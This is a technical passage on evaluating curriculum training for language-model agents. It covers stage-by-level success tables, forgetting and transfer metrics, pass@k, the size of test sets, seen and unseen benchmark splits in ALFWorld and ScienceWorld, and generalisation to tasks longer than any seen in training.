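These reverse curricula for language-model agents rely on successful trajectories, whereas the robotics method generated starting points by moving randomly from the goal. Successful trajectories are scarcest for the tasks where the agent needs the most help. TCOD's back-to-front version collects reference trajectories by giving the teacher ten attempts at each task, so a task the teacher never solves has no reference. The front-to-back version avoids this step. The ROLL team also found that some expert demonstrations passed their tests despite logical errors, and an agent that starts from the middle of such a demonstration inherits those errors.

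The developer must also be able to restore the environment to a midpoint. Replaying the reference's actions is enough in a simulator that always responds the same way. On a live travel site, the flight may have sold out since the reference was recorded, and if it hasn't, replaying the booking would buy another ticket. Depth Before Breadth has a stricter requirement, because it must restart from situations the agent has just reached, including ones that appear in no reference.

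The shorter attempts can save compute when the environment is quick to restore. Kim and colleagues' threshold curricula used about 8% less GPU time than GRPO on BFCL and 21% less on AppWorld, where success on the standard test set also rose from 43.1% to 47.2%. TCOD cut training time by up to 32% compared with ordinary distillation. For tasks that run for hours, replaying the reference could also take hours, so the developer would need a saved copy of the environment at each starting point.

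## Testing every checkpoint on every difficulty level

Developers can find out when an agent improved by testing every checkpoint on every level, including levels the agent had not yet trained on. A higher score at the end of a curriculum does not show that the last stage taught anything, because the agent may have gained the skill several stages earlier. Du and colleagues ran a similar test when they started three checkpoints from the same positions along a reference trajectory.

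### The stage-by-level table

Suppose a curriculum has n levels and trains on one level per stage. Let R(i, j) be the success rate on level j for the checkpoint saved after stage i. Row 0 is for the model before the curriculum begins. Every checkpoint needs the same interaction budget and the same test tasks, which must be kept out of training.

The total improvement on level j is R(n, j) − R(0, j), and it has three parts:

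- Gain during earlier stages: R(j−1, j) − R(0, j)
- Gain during the level's own stage: R(j, j) − R(j−1, j)
- Change during later stages: R(n, j) − R(j, j)

Suppose a travel agent completes 10% of three-service trips before training, 30% after the stages on one and two services, 35% after the stage on three services, and 33% at the end. It improved by 23 points overall, but 20 of those came before it practised any three-service trips.

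If the change during later stages is negative, the agent has forgotten something. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, measure forgetting from the best earlier score instead of the score after the level's own stage:

F(k, j) = max_{1 ≤ i < k} R(i, j) − R(k, j)

In their example, accuracy on one task is 70% after its own stage, then 80%, 60% and 50%. Forgetting by this measure is 30 points, the drop from 80% to 50%. Comparing the last score with the first gives only 20, because it leaves out the temporary rise to 80%. But the best score may be partly luck, so the measure tends to overstate forgetting when the tests are small.

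These measures come from continual learning, the study of models that learn a series of tasks one after another. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, introduced the table and two averages over it:

Backward transfer = 1/(n−1) · Σ_{j=1}^{n−1} [R(n, j) − R(j, j)]

Forward transfer = 1/(n−1) · Σ_{j=2}^{n} [R(j−1, j) − b_j]

Here b_j is the accuracy on task j of a network with random weights. That is a poor baseline for a language model, which can already do a lot before the curriculum starts. *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models* (Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros, 2026) therefore replaces it with the model's score before fine-tuning, R(0, j). The paper also reports the gain on each task during its own stage, called the immediate adaptation gain.

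The survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026) lists forward transfer, backward transfer, forgetting and average performance as the main measures for language models, and warns that a high average can hide uneven results. With a curriculum, the average over levels is especially uninformative, because a large gain on easy tasks can raise it even when there is no gain on hard ones.

### When the h1 model learned longer chains

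Motwani and colleagues published a full table for h1, a Qwen2.5-3B model trained on chains of one to five school mathematics problems. Each training step used 16 attempts at one chain. The tests also included chains of six to eight problems, which were not used in training. Bold marks the chain length used in each training stage.

| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
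| Untrained | 82.8% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 6.7% | 3.6% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| After stage 1 | **83.2%** | 39.4% | 18.4% | 2.9% | 2.1% | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| After stage 2 | 85.9% | **56.2%** | 28.6% | 12.1% | 6.3% | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| After stage 3 | 84.9% | 56.2% | **37.8%** | 15.5% | 8.6% | 3.3% | 3.2% | 0.2% |
| After stage 4 | 85.5% | 57.1% | 40.1% | **18.2%** | 9.2% | 3.5% | 3.2% | 1.7% |
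| After stage 5 | 86.0% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 18.8% | **9.8%** | 3.5% | 3.2% | 2.2% |

The next table splits each improvement into its three parts, in percentage points calculated from the unrounded scores.

| Length | Earlier stages | Own stage | Later stages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +4.4 | +16.8 | +2.3 | +23.5 |
| 3 | +8.5 | +9.2 | −1.4 | +16.3 |
| 4 | +8.9 | +2.7 | +0.5 | +12.1 |
| 5 | +5.7 | +0.6 | none | +6.3 |

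Accuracy on two-problem chains rose mostly during the stage that trained on them, from 39.4% to 56.2%. Longer chains gained less from their own stage. Four-problem chains gained 9.1 points in stage 2 but only 2.7 in their own stage, and five-problem chains gained 0.6 in theirs. The reported percentages fit a test set of 336 five-problem chains, in which case the 0.6-point gain is two more chains solved, 33 instead of 31.

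The final model solved almost three times as many five-problem chains as the untrained model, but it had made about nine-tenths of that improvement before it trained on any chains of that length. Someone who saw only the first and last rows could easily conclude that the model learned to solve five-problem chains by practising them.

A model can score higher on long chains without getting better at the later problems, because better work on the first four problems also raises the score at length 5. Dividing accuracy at length 5 by accuracy at length 4 gives a rough measure of reliability on the fifth problem. This ratio was 53% before training and 52% at the end. It is noisy, because the untrained model solved only 12 of the five-problem chains, but it gives no sign that the model improved on the fifth problem.

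Each stage's gain also depends on the model's accuracy after the previous stage. Stage 1 lowered accuracy at length 4 from 6.7% to 2.9%, so nearly four of the nine percentage points gained in stage 2 only made up for that loss. The loss may have been specific to this run, because a longer run on single problems ended at 6.7%.

Llama-3.2-3B followed a similar pattern. Its accuracy on three-problem chains rose from 4.4% to 16.0% before the stage that trained on them, which added only 1.4 points. Qwen2.5-7B, trained on chains of harder problems from the MATH dataset, gained 2.9 points on four-problem chains in earlier stages and 2.5 in the stage that trained on them. For that model, the last stage mattered about as much as the earlier ones, although both gains are small.

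Another h1 experiment suggests that the model needed little practice on the longest chains. When Motwani and colleagues cut the number of four-problem training chains from 100 to 50 and added more single problems, accuracy at length 4 fell from 16.6% to 16.1%, though this curriculum used 24% more training tokens.

The table also shows why the two ways of measuring forgetting can give different results. Accuracy on three-problem chains was 37.8% after stage 3, the level's own stage, 40.1% after stage 4 and 36.4% at the end. The loss is 1.4 points measured from the end of stage 3 and 3.7 points measured from the best earlier score. Even the larger loss is only 11 chains out of 294, which could easily be chance.

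### The equal-compute baselines

The stage-by-level table describes one training run, so it cannot show whether a different run would have done better. Motwani and colleagues also trained three models without a curriculum, using as much compute as the full curriculum.

| Training | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 6.7% | 3.6% |
| Single problems only | 86.8% | 37.1% | 21.4% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
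| Five-problem chains only | 82.7% | 43.4% | 20.4% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| Mixed lengths | 82.8% | 12.7% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Curriculum | 86.0% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 18.8% | 9.8% |

Extra training on single problems barely helped with chains, so the later stages together taught something that this extra training did not. Training only on five-problem chains left the model worse at them than before, as the theory predicts when almost every attempt fails, although it improved accuracy on two-problem chains.

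Mixed training, which tests whether the order matters, ended far below the untrained model on chains. At length 2, the curriculum scored 45.9 points higher than mixed training. About half of that gap, 22.4 points, exists because mixed training made the model worse, and only the rest is because the curriculum made it better.

A baseline this weak cannot show how much the order helped. The comparison shows that not all training on these chains works equally well with this setup, but it gives little evidence of what competent mixed training would achieve. Ran-Milo and colleagues trained a language model of the same size on a uniform mixture of difficulty levels, and it did very well on the hardest level, though on a different task.

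The collapse is also surprising because Motwani and colleagues chose each run's best checkpoint by its validation score, and an early checkpoint should have been close to the untrained model's 35.1%. The damage may have occurred before the first saved checkpoint, or the validation score may have depended heavily on single problems, where accuracy did not change. The limit on answer length could also have contributed. The curriculum raised it from 768 tokens for single problems to 1,536 for the longest chains, and if the mixed run's limit was too low, it would have cut off many correct solutions. Repeating the mixed run with several learning rates and answer limits would help identify the cause.

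Continual-learning research usually treats mixed training as a target that sequential training struggles to reach. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained a small network to recognise digits rotated by 20 different angles. It reached 83% average accuracy when the examples came in random order and 53% when it learned one angle at a time. Chaudhry and colleagues use mixed training as the reference for a measure called intransigence, which is the accuracy of a jointly trained model minus that of the sequential one. For five-problem chains in h1, intransigence is 0.0 − 9.8 = −9.8 points. A negative value is meant to show that the earlier tasks helped, but it can also occur because the joint training went wrong.

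### Linking a gain to a stage

Even an accurate table shows only that a gain happened during a stage. The extra training steps might have produced it regardless of which tasks the stage used. Three kinds of control run can help to separate these explanations:

- **Extend the previous stage.** Train the previous checkpoint for the same number of extra steps on the level it already knows. If it improves just as much on the harder level, the new tasks were unnecessary.
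- **Remove the stage.** Run the rest of the curriculum without it, ideally giving its training steps to the other stages. The loss at the end estimates what the stage contributed.
- **Train on the hard level alone.** Use the whole curriculum's compute on that level. If this does as well, the easier levels were unnecessary.

The single-problem baseline in h1 extends stage 1. To test stage 5 in the same way, Motwani and colleagues would train the stage 4 checkpoint on four-problem chains for another 200 steps, the length of a stage. This would be a clean comparison because stages 4 and 5 had the same limit on answer length, whereas between most earlier stages the limit rose along with the number of problems.

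Some researchers use the hard-level-alone run to define forward transfer. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026), a study of robot control, defines it as the score after a task's own stage minus the score of a model trained on that task alone. For length 5 in h1, this gives 9.8 − 1.5 = 8.3 points. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's version, with the untrained model as the baseline, gives 5.7. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a third version, which compares how quickly the two models learn by the area under their learning curves. "Forward transfer" scores from different papers may therefore not measure the same thing.

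One example of stage removal comes from *Seeing Parts, Reasoning about Worlds* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which trained a model to answer questions about partly hidden tabletop scenes. Stage 1 taught it to identify objects and estimate which parts of the table were visible. Stage 2 taught it which complete scenes were consistent with the images. Stage 3 trained it to answer questions while continuing both earlier exercises. The test had 2,000 questions about rooms used in training and 3,000 about new ones.

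| Training | Rooms from training | New rooms |
|---|---|---|
| All three stages | 85.2% | 50.4% |
| Without stage 1 | 52.4% | 39.1% |
| Without stage 2 | 82.4% | 47.7% |
| Without stages 1 and 2 | 46.4% | 36.2% |
| All three, but only questions in stage 3 | 82.0% | 47.5% |

Removing stage 1 lowered performance on new rooms by 11.4 points, compared with 2.7 for stage 2. The results support the claim that the first stage mattered, since stage 3 included the same exercises but the model did not learn the same things from it. They are less useful for comparing the two stages, because removing stage 1 removed 10,000 updates, while removing stage 2 removed only 4,000. Wang and colleagues also ran each version only once, and a difference as small as 2.7 points might change substantially in another run.

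Their stages also differ in the kind of training signal, not in difficulty, and the model does not act in an environment. The method would work the same way for an agent's curriculum, but the result is not evidence that easy tasks should come first.

When a stage changes two things at once, removing it shows only their combined effect. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested checkpoints from the pretraining of a 30-billion-parameter model, before any instruction training. Its method, ASAP, gives the model the start of an agent's log, lets it continue the log, and runs each command it writes. On the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench Verified, single-attempt success rose from 10.2% at the end of stage 2 to 27.3% at the end of stage 3.

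Stage 3 introduced text resembling agent trajectories and also extended the training context from 8,000 tokens to 32,000, an overlap that Qin and colleagues acknowledge. The stage 2 checkpoint had to work beyond its training context during the test, so its low score could partly reflect difficulty with long inputs. Stage 4 extended the context again, to 128,000 tokens, but raised the score by only 2.7 points. The agent data may therefore have mattered more, unless 32,000 tokens was already enough for most of the tasks.

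They also tested a checkpoint two-thirds of the way through stage 3, which had already reached 23.0%. This helps show when the model improved, but the cause remains uncertain because both changes took effect at the start of the stage. As with Nanbeige4.2-3B's supervised stages, separating their effects would take runs that make only one of the changes.

### New skills and better sampling

Suppose the controls show that a stage caused a gain. The stage may have taught the agent something it could not do before, or made it do more reliably what it could already do occasionally. Researchers try to distinguish these with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, then

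pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

To estimate it, they usually make n attempts, where n is at least k, and count the successes c. The estimate is the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain at least one success:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Averaging over tasks gives the benchmark score.

If training raises p, the success rate per attempt, from 2% to 20%, pass@1 increases tenfold. But pass@128 was already 92% before training, so the model could already do the task, and training mainly made it succeed more often. If p had been zero before training, the untrained model would have scored zero at every k, and the trained model would score higher however large k became.

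In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models trained with reinforcement learning to their starting models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models caught up and usually overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter starting model led by about 9 points with 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning had made existing solutions more likely while narrowing the range of problems the model could solve.

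A model with enough attempts may guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues read each model's correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved, those it got right at least once but in less than 5% of attempts. The starting model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Results were similar on programming tasks, where a guess is unlikely to pass a full set of software tests.

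Motwani and colleagues argue that their curriculum is an exception. They tested the final h1 model on chains of six, seven and eight problems with up to 128 attempts, and it stayed well ahead of the untrained model. A model trained only on single problems soon converged with the untrained one, much as Yue and colleagues would expect. The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Reinforcement learning on a standard dataset may mostly improve sampling, while training on tasks that require a new combination of skills may do more.

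The strength of the h1 evidence depends partly on what counts as new. A model that succeeds on 0.1% of attempts has only a 12% chance of solving the task at least once in 128 attempts, so it looks almost incapable. Yue and colleagues point out that, with enough attempts, even random text would contain a correct solution. The h1 result shows that the model gained solutions that were very rare before training, which matters in practice whether or not they were strictly absent.

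Later work has weakened the case that a fall in pass@k means a model learned nothing new. A benchmark average can fall even while the model learns to solve some new problems, if it loses the ability to solve others. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked only the problems that the starting model failed to solve in 256 attempts, and found that some became solvable during training. Such a test should be compared with a fresh set of attempts by the starting model, which would probably also solve some of these problems if it tried again. A problem with a 0.5% success rate has a 28% chance of going unsolved in 256 attempts.

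*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the losses to problems the model rarely solves. Most groups of attempts at these problems contain no success, so training may settle on a wrong answer before any attempt reaches the right one. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) similarly interprets the point where the curves cross as a shift of success between problems, not as an absolute limit on what the starting model can learn. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) argues instead that every gain in pass@1 comes with a loss in pass@k.

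*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), the most relevant study for agents, varied both the number of attempts and the number of rounds of tool use. The trained agent's lead over its starting model grew with more attempts, the opposite of the usual result in mathematics. Most of the improvement came from how the agent used the information it retrieved, not from what it searched for. The paper's explanation is that training shifted the agent towards strategies the starting model already had, and these then led to correct answers more often. An agent can therefore solve new tasks by combining old behaviours more effectively.

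A high pass@k does not show that a model is reliable. Qin and colleagues found that one model, Qwen3-30B, solved 24.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks at least once in eight attempts, but solved none in all eight. For a curriculum, the useful comparison is between the checkpoints just before and after a stage, at both small and large k. If the h1 checkpoints from stages 4 and 5 had the same pass@128 on five-problem chains, the last stage would have made no new chains solvable within 128 attempts. The published comparison is between the final and untrained models, so it does not test this.

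### How many test tasks are needed

Many of the gains in a stage-by-level table are only a few points, and small tests cannot measure them. If an agent makes one attempt at each of n tasks and succeeds at a rate p, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

With 50 tasks and a 20% success rate, the standard error is 5.7 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 31%. The difference between two checkpoints tested on separate sets of 50 tasks has a standard error of 8 points, so even a 10-point gain could be chance. For a 3-point gain to equal two standard errors, each checkpoint would need to be tested on about 1,400 tasks.

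By the same calculation, the 16.8-point gain on two-problem chains in h1 is more than five standard errors, and the 9.1-point gain at length 4 in stage 2 is almost five. The gain at length 4 from training on that length is about one standard error. At length 5, the gain is 0.6 points, with a standard error of 2.3. The table is good evidence that stage 2 helped with longer chains, but it is too imprecise to tell whether stage 5 taught the model a little or nothing.

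Testing both checkpoints on the same tasks usually gives a more precise comparison, because only the tasks whose outcomes change affect the difference. Suppose one checkpoint solves 10 of 50 tasks and the next solves 15. If the second solves the same 10 tasks and 5 more, the standard error of the gain is 4.2 percentage points. If it solves 9 new tasks but fails 4 that the first one solved, the standard error is 7.1 points. The success rates are the same in both cases, so developers should publish the results for each task.

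Running each task several times also helps, but less than using those extra attempts on new tasks. If every task has a 20% chance of success, eight attempts at each of 50 tasks reduce the standard error from 5.7 percentage points to 2. But if the agent always solves ten of the tasks and never solves the other forty, repeating them adds no information about its success rate on new ones.

A full table also offers many chances to find a pattern by accident. The h1 table has six checkpoints and eight lengths, which makes 40 changes from one stage to the next. Even if training had no effect, about two of them would pass the usual 5% test for significance. It is safer to decide before running the tests which changes matter, such as each level's gain during its own stage.

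None of these calculations includes the variation between training runs. Paula and colleagues averaged three runs with different random seeds, which is easier with models of about a billion parameters than with large agents. When repeating the whole curriculum would take too much compute, a developer can repeat one stage several times from the same earlier checkpoint. This shows how much that stage's gain varies, but leaves out any variation from earlier stages.

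## What seen and unseen test scenarios hold out

A stage-by-level table needs test tasks that the agent did not train on. Many benchmarks offer two sets of them, labelled seen and unseen, and papers often treat the unseen score as the test of whether an agent learned something general. What "unseen" guarantees varies, because a test task can be new in several ways:

| What is new | Example |
|---|---|
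| Placement of objects | The apple is in a drawer, but in training it was on the table |
| Room | The apple is in a kitchen the agent has never visited |
| Task variation | The agent must boil lead after practising with water |
| Combination | The agent must put a watch in a safe, after handling watches and safes only in separate tasks |
| Tools | The agent must use a booking service whose functions it has never called |
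| Length | The agent must perform sixteen operations after practising with four |

A new scenario is not necessarily harder. An unfamiliar kitchen with three cupboards is easier to search than a familiar one with thirty. CrossEnv holds out new combinations, which may be harder, but only if the combined parts affect each other.

### What ALFWorld and ScienceWorld guarantee

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) uses a household simulator built from 120 rooms. It has six types of task: moving an object, examining one under a lamp, putting one away after cleaning, heating or cooling it, and putting away two objects. The 140 seen test tasks repeat a task type, object, destination and room from training, but the objects are in different places and quantities. The 134 unseen tasks all take place in rooms absent from training, with different furniture and layouts, though the object and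 its destination may have been paired in training.

All six task types appear in training and in both test sets, so the unseen score doesn't measure performance on new types of task. New rooms may also matter less in the text version, which most language-model agents use, because a new room there is mainly a new list of furniture. The benchmark's original agent solved 40% of seen tasks and 35% of unseen tasks in the text version. In the visual version, where it had to recognise objects in images, it solved 19% of seen tasks and 10% of unseen tasks.

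*ScienceWorld* (Wang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) instead holds out variations of each task. It defines 30 tasks, such as boiling a substance or growing a plant, across ten school science topics. Each task has between 10 and 1,400 variations, which change the key object, the agent's starting location and some of the furnishings. Half of each task's variations go to the training set, a quarter to the development set and a quarter to the test set. By design, some substances, animals and plants appear only in the development and test sets.

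Every ScienceWorld set therefore has the same 30 tasks and the same building. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) describes the building as a fixed ten-room house where the relevant objects' possible locations vary far less than in ALFWorld. Unlike an unseen ALFWorld task, which has a new room, an unseen ScienceWorld task may have a new substance in a familiar room.

### How later papers changed the splits

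*Trial and Error* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2024) trained agents on pairs of failed and successful trajectories. For ScienceWorld, it used the original development set as its seen test and the original test set as its unseen test. The "seen" label conflicts with the benchmark paper, which puts new substances, animals and plants in both sets. The "seen" score therefore probably depends partly on how well agents handle novelty, which the "unseen" score is meant to measure.

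They also left out Tasks 9 and 10 (friction and genetics in the benchmark's numbering) because the solutions were too long. This saves compute, but it removes some of the tasks that would be most useful for studying long horizons.

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (Zhen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the unseen tasks in both benchmarks as having a "novel mechanism or object". Neither benchmark paper says that unseen tasks always have a new mechanism, and in ALFWorld only the room is guaranteed to be new. Zhen, Yu and colleagues' unseen ScienceWorld set has 211 tasks, while Song and colleagues' has 241, so scores with the same label can come from different tests.

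The number of steps can also differ. Song and colleagues tell the agent that it can teleport to any room and that all containers are already open. In an example from Zhen and colleagues, the agent has to boil water and starts in the art studio. To reach the kitchen, it opens two doors and walks through each, which takes four actions instead of the one needed to teleport.

Even on a fixed set of tasks, an agent can do worse on unseen tasks by one measure and better by another. On ScienceWorld, the average reward of Song and colleagues' supervised baseline fell from 67.4 on seen tasks to 53.0 on unseen ones, while its success rate rose from 70.6% to 73.5%. The two measures can diverge this way because an attempt counts as a success when the simulator reaches a set end state, even if the agent has not earned the full reward.

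This affects the paper's claim that its method generalises especially well. Average reward rose by 12 points on unseen tasks, a relative gain of about 22%, and by 6.4 points on seen tasks. But success rate rose by 4.7 points on unseen tasks and 9.7 points on seen ones.

### Crossing difficulty with novelty

An agent can do well on unseen tasks using only what it learned in the first stage of a curriculum. Suppose the first stage teaches it to find one object and put it away, and the last stage teaches it to chill two apples and put both on the counter. The first stage alone may prepare it to find and move a single mug in a new kitchen, so it could score well on unseen tasks like that one even if the last stage taught it nothing.

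An agent's score can fall by very different amounts on unfamiliar tasks and on hard ones. In the TCOD distillation experiments on ALFWorld, the larger student trained without a curriculum scored about 3 points lower in new rooms than in familiar ones, but about 60 points lower on a hard set of training tasks. The drop in new rooms can also be large, as it was for the model that answered questions about partly hidden tabletop scenes, which scored about 35 points lower.

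A developer can separate the two by testing easy and hard tasks in both seen and unseen scenarios:

| | Seen scenarios | Unseen scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy tasks** | One apple, in a kitchen from training. Shows whether the agent still has the early skill. | One apple, in a new kitchen. Shows whether the early skill works in new places. |
| **Hard tasks** | Two chilled apples, in a kitchen from training. Shows whether the agent can do the harder task in familiar places. | Two chilled apples, in a new kitchen. Shows whether it can do the harder task in new places. |

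The most useful comparison is between the checkpoints just before and just after a stage, on all four kinds of task. If success on hard tasks rises from 30% to 60% in familiar kitchens but stays at 20% in new ones, the agent has probably learned particular kitchens. If it improves equally on easy and hard tasks in new kitchens, it may only have become better at searching them. The best evidence that it learned a harder skill is that it improves on hard tasks in both kinds of kitchen but changes little on easy tasks where it still had room to improve.

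Even that pattern has another explanation when the hard tasks are longer. If an agent's reliability on each step rises from 90% to 95%, its success rate rises from 66% to 81% on four-step tasks and from 28% to 54% on twelve-step tasks. Success on the longer tasks improves more, even though the agent has learned no new kind of step. The easy and hard tasks should therefore take about the same number of steps where possible.

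ScienceWorld has a pair of tasks that comes close to this. In one, the agent must find out whether a named object, such as a metal fork, conducts electricity. In the other, the object is something like "unknown substance B". An agent could answer the first from general knowledge, but the second requires it to build a circuit and test the substance. On average, Zhen and colleagues' agent scored 78.3 in 19.7 steps with known objects and 70.0 in 18.7 steps with unknown ones. With ten tasks of each kind, the gap in scores could be due to chance, but the difference in steps is probably too small to explain it.

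Easy tasks can also reveal harm from training that a test made up only of long tasks would miss. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) reports that training on longer trajectories made an agent more persistent, which helped on command-line tasks that required recovery from errors but hurt on some simpler ones. On one text-editor task, the 8K model succeeded in five of eight attempts, while the 16K model, trained at a longer horizon, succeeded in three and took nearly twice as long. On a simple web-scraping task, the 16K model often wrote a working script, noticed a minor formatting problem and then broke the script while trying to fix it.

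### When the average is close to 100%

The unseen average becomes less informative as agents improve. Zhen and colleagues' agent, STEP-HRL, divides each task into subtasks and keeps a short summary of its progress on the current one. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it solves 97.8% of ALFWorld's unseen tasks, but its failures are all of one type:

| Task type | Unseen tasks | Success | Average steps per success |
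|---|---|---|---|
| Move an object | 24 | 100% | 12.7 |
| Examine under a lamp | 18 | 100% | 13.3 |
| Clean and put away | 31 | 100% | 10.6 |
| Heat and put away | 23 | 100% | 17.1 |
| Cool and put away | 21 | 100% | 15.7 |
| Put away two objects | 17 | 82.4% | 21.8 |

The agent failed 3 of 134 tasks, and all three were among the 17 two-object tasks. If failures were spread at random, the chance of this would be about 0.2%. Two-object tasks are therefore probably harder for the agent, although 17 tasks are too few to show how much harder.

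If another training stage taught the agent to solve every two-object task, its score on that type would rise by 17.6 points but its average by only 2.2. A developer who looked only at the average could mistake the improvement for noise. No later checkpoint could show any improvement on the five other types.

The score for a single type does not explain the failures, however. The reported averages imply that the three failed attempts lasted about 49 steps each, and the limit was 50. The agent may have been unable to finish, or it may have needed a few more steps. Retesting it with a higher limit would help distinguish these possibilities.

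Splitting results by task type also prevents a misleading comparison between the seen and unseen averages. Two-object tasks make up 17% of ALFWorld's seen test but only 13% of its unseen test. An agent that solves 20% of the two-object tasks and 80% of the others, in both seen and unseen rooms, would score 69.7% on the seen test and 72.4% on the unseen one, so it would appear to do better in new rooms. Song and colleagues' supervised agent scored 67.2% on unseen ALFWorld tasks and 60.0% on seen ones. The mix of types may explain part of that gap, and chance could account for the rest.

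STEP-HRL averaged 77.8 on ScienceWorld's unseen tasks, but its scores varied widely by task type. A third of those tasks ask the agent to find a certain kind of object or compare the lifespans of animals. STEP-HRL scored at least 97.5 on each of these types, and its successful attempts at them averaged fewer than 12 steps. At the other extreme, it scored 21.2 on a task about renewable and non-renewable energy.

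It scored 98.8 on growing a plant and 43.4 on growing a fruit. The pair is especially informative for a curriculum because the second task continues from the first. Once the plant flowers, something must pollinate it before it can bear fruit. No attempt to grow a fruit fully succeeded, and the average attempt used 46.4 of the 50 steps allowed, so the step limit may partly explain this failure too. *Act More, Decide Less* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) again reports results on the seen and unseen splits of both benchmarks, so these distinctions still matter for new work.

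### Tasks longer than any in training

Length generalisation is success on tasks longer than any in training. It matters for curricula because a developer may be unable to afford training on the longest tasks, or may have none to train on. For example, the h1 model was trained on chains of up to five problems and made small gains on chains of six to eight.

Success normally falls somewhat as tasks get longer because errors compound, as *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) illustrates with Sudoku puzzles that require at least 5, 10 or 15 actions. Tests of length generalisation therefore need to check whether success falls faster than a constant error rate per action would predict.

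In *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (ICML, 2026), Kim, Cho and colleagues built tasks with the same rules and the same kind of reasoning but different numbers of actions. Increasing the length alone made training unstable. They attribute this to the difficulty of finding successful attempts and working out which actions deserved credit.

*On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* then reduces the horizon during training in two ways. One lets the agent use larger actions that each bundle several steps, and the other divides the goal into subgoals. It reports that both made training more stable and improved performance on Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation. Models trained at reduced horizons also did better when tested on longer versions of the tasks.

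*Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* gives a theoretical reason why this can happen. It links success on distant goals to planning invariance, which means the agent chooses the same action for a distant goal as for a waypoint on the way there. An agent with this property can reach a distant goal through a series of nearby ones. The paper proves that such agents are possible under certain assumptions, but it does not prove that ordinary training produces them.

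In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer*, Nie, Lan and colleagues (2026) found a case where training on short tasks did not transfer. Their agents process tables in workflows of 4, 8 or 16 operations, such as sorting rows and then selecting columns. At each step, the agent sees all the tables produced so far and two candidates for the next operation, one of them correct. It chooses one and writes the command. The software rejects a wrong choice, and the agent may try again until it has used twice the required number of calls.

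They fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on correct actions and tested it on 20 workflows of each length:

| Training and display | 4 operations | 8 operations | 16 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning, all tables shown | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained on 4 operations, all tables shown | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| Trained on the length tested, all tables shown | 20 | 20 | 17 |
| Trained on 4 operations, only relevant tables shown | not reported | 20 | 18 |

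The model trained on four operations solved every four-operation workflow, 25% of those with eight operations and none with sixteen. Accumulated errors cannot explain this, because if each step had the same independent chance of failure, a model that solved 25% at eight operations would solve only 50% at four.

Nie and colleagues tested individual choices by putting the model in correct intermediate states, so that its earlier mistakes could not affect the result. After the fourth operation, it chose correctly 68.8% of the time in eight-operation workflows and 50.4% in sixteen-operation ones. Guessing between two candidates would give about 50%.

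The last row of the table comes from the same weights as the second. The only change was to hide the contents of every table except the inputs to the correct next operation. The model could therefore carry out long workflows, but not when it had to find the relevant tables in a growing display. This compact view also reveals part of the answer by showing which tables matter.

To check how much that hint contributed, Nie and colleagues named the relevant inputs in both displays. On sixteen-operation workflows, the model then solved 7 of 20 with all tables shown and 19 of 20 with the irrelevant ones hidden, so the hint helped but did not close the gap. Longer input alone does not fully explain the gap either, since in another test, adding eight irrelevant tables more than quadrupled the prompt's length but lowered success only from 8 to 7 of 20.

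Three models trained with the compact view on sixteen-operation workflows each completed all 50 test workflows in that view, but none when all tables were shown. A model can therefore fail on unseen tasks of a familiar length because the display has changed. Developers who compare checkpoints should keep both the observation format and the budget fixed.

### Why the two studies of length differ

The results of Kim and colleagues and Nie and colleagues are compatible, because the studies shortened training in different ways and made different comparisons.

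| | Kim and colleagues | Nie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Sudoku, Rush Hour and web navigation | Table-processing workflows |
| Training method | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning on correct actions |
| How they shortened training | Larger actions or subgoals | Workflows with fewer operations |
| Main comparison | Models trained with and without a reduced horizon | One model on short and long workflows |

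The training method probably matters. A shorter horizon helps reinforcement learning by making successes more common, but supervised fine-tuning already supplies a correct answer at every step. With the same number of example actions, Nie and colleagues' model did much better on sixteen-operation workflows when it trained on workflows of that length.

How the studies shortened the horizon may also matter. An agent that uses larger actions can work through an entire long task in a few decisions, so it sees the later states during training. A model trained on four-operation workflows never sees the crowded display that follows the tenth operation. Length generalisation could be easier in Sudoku because the grid stays the same size however many moves are left, although the agent's history still grows if the software keeps it.

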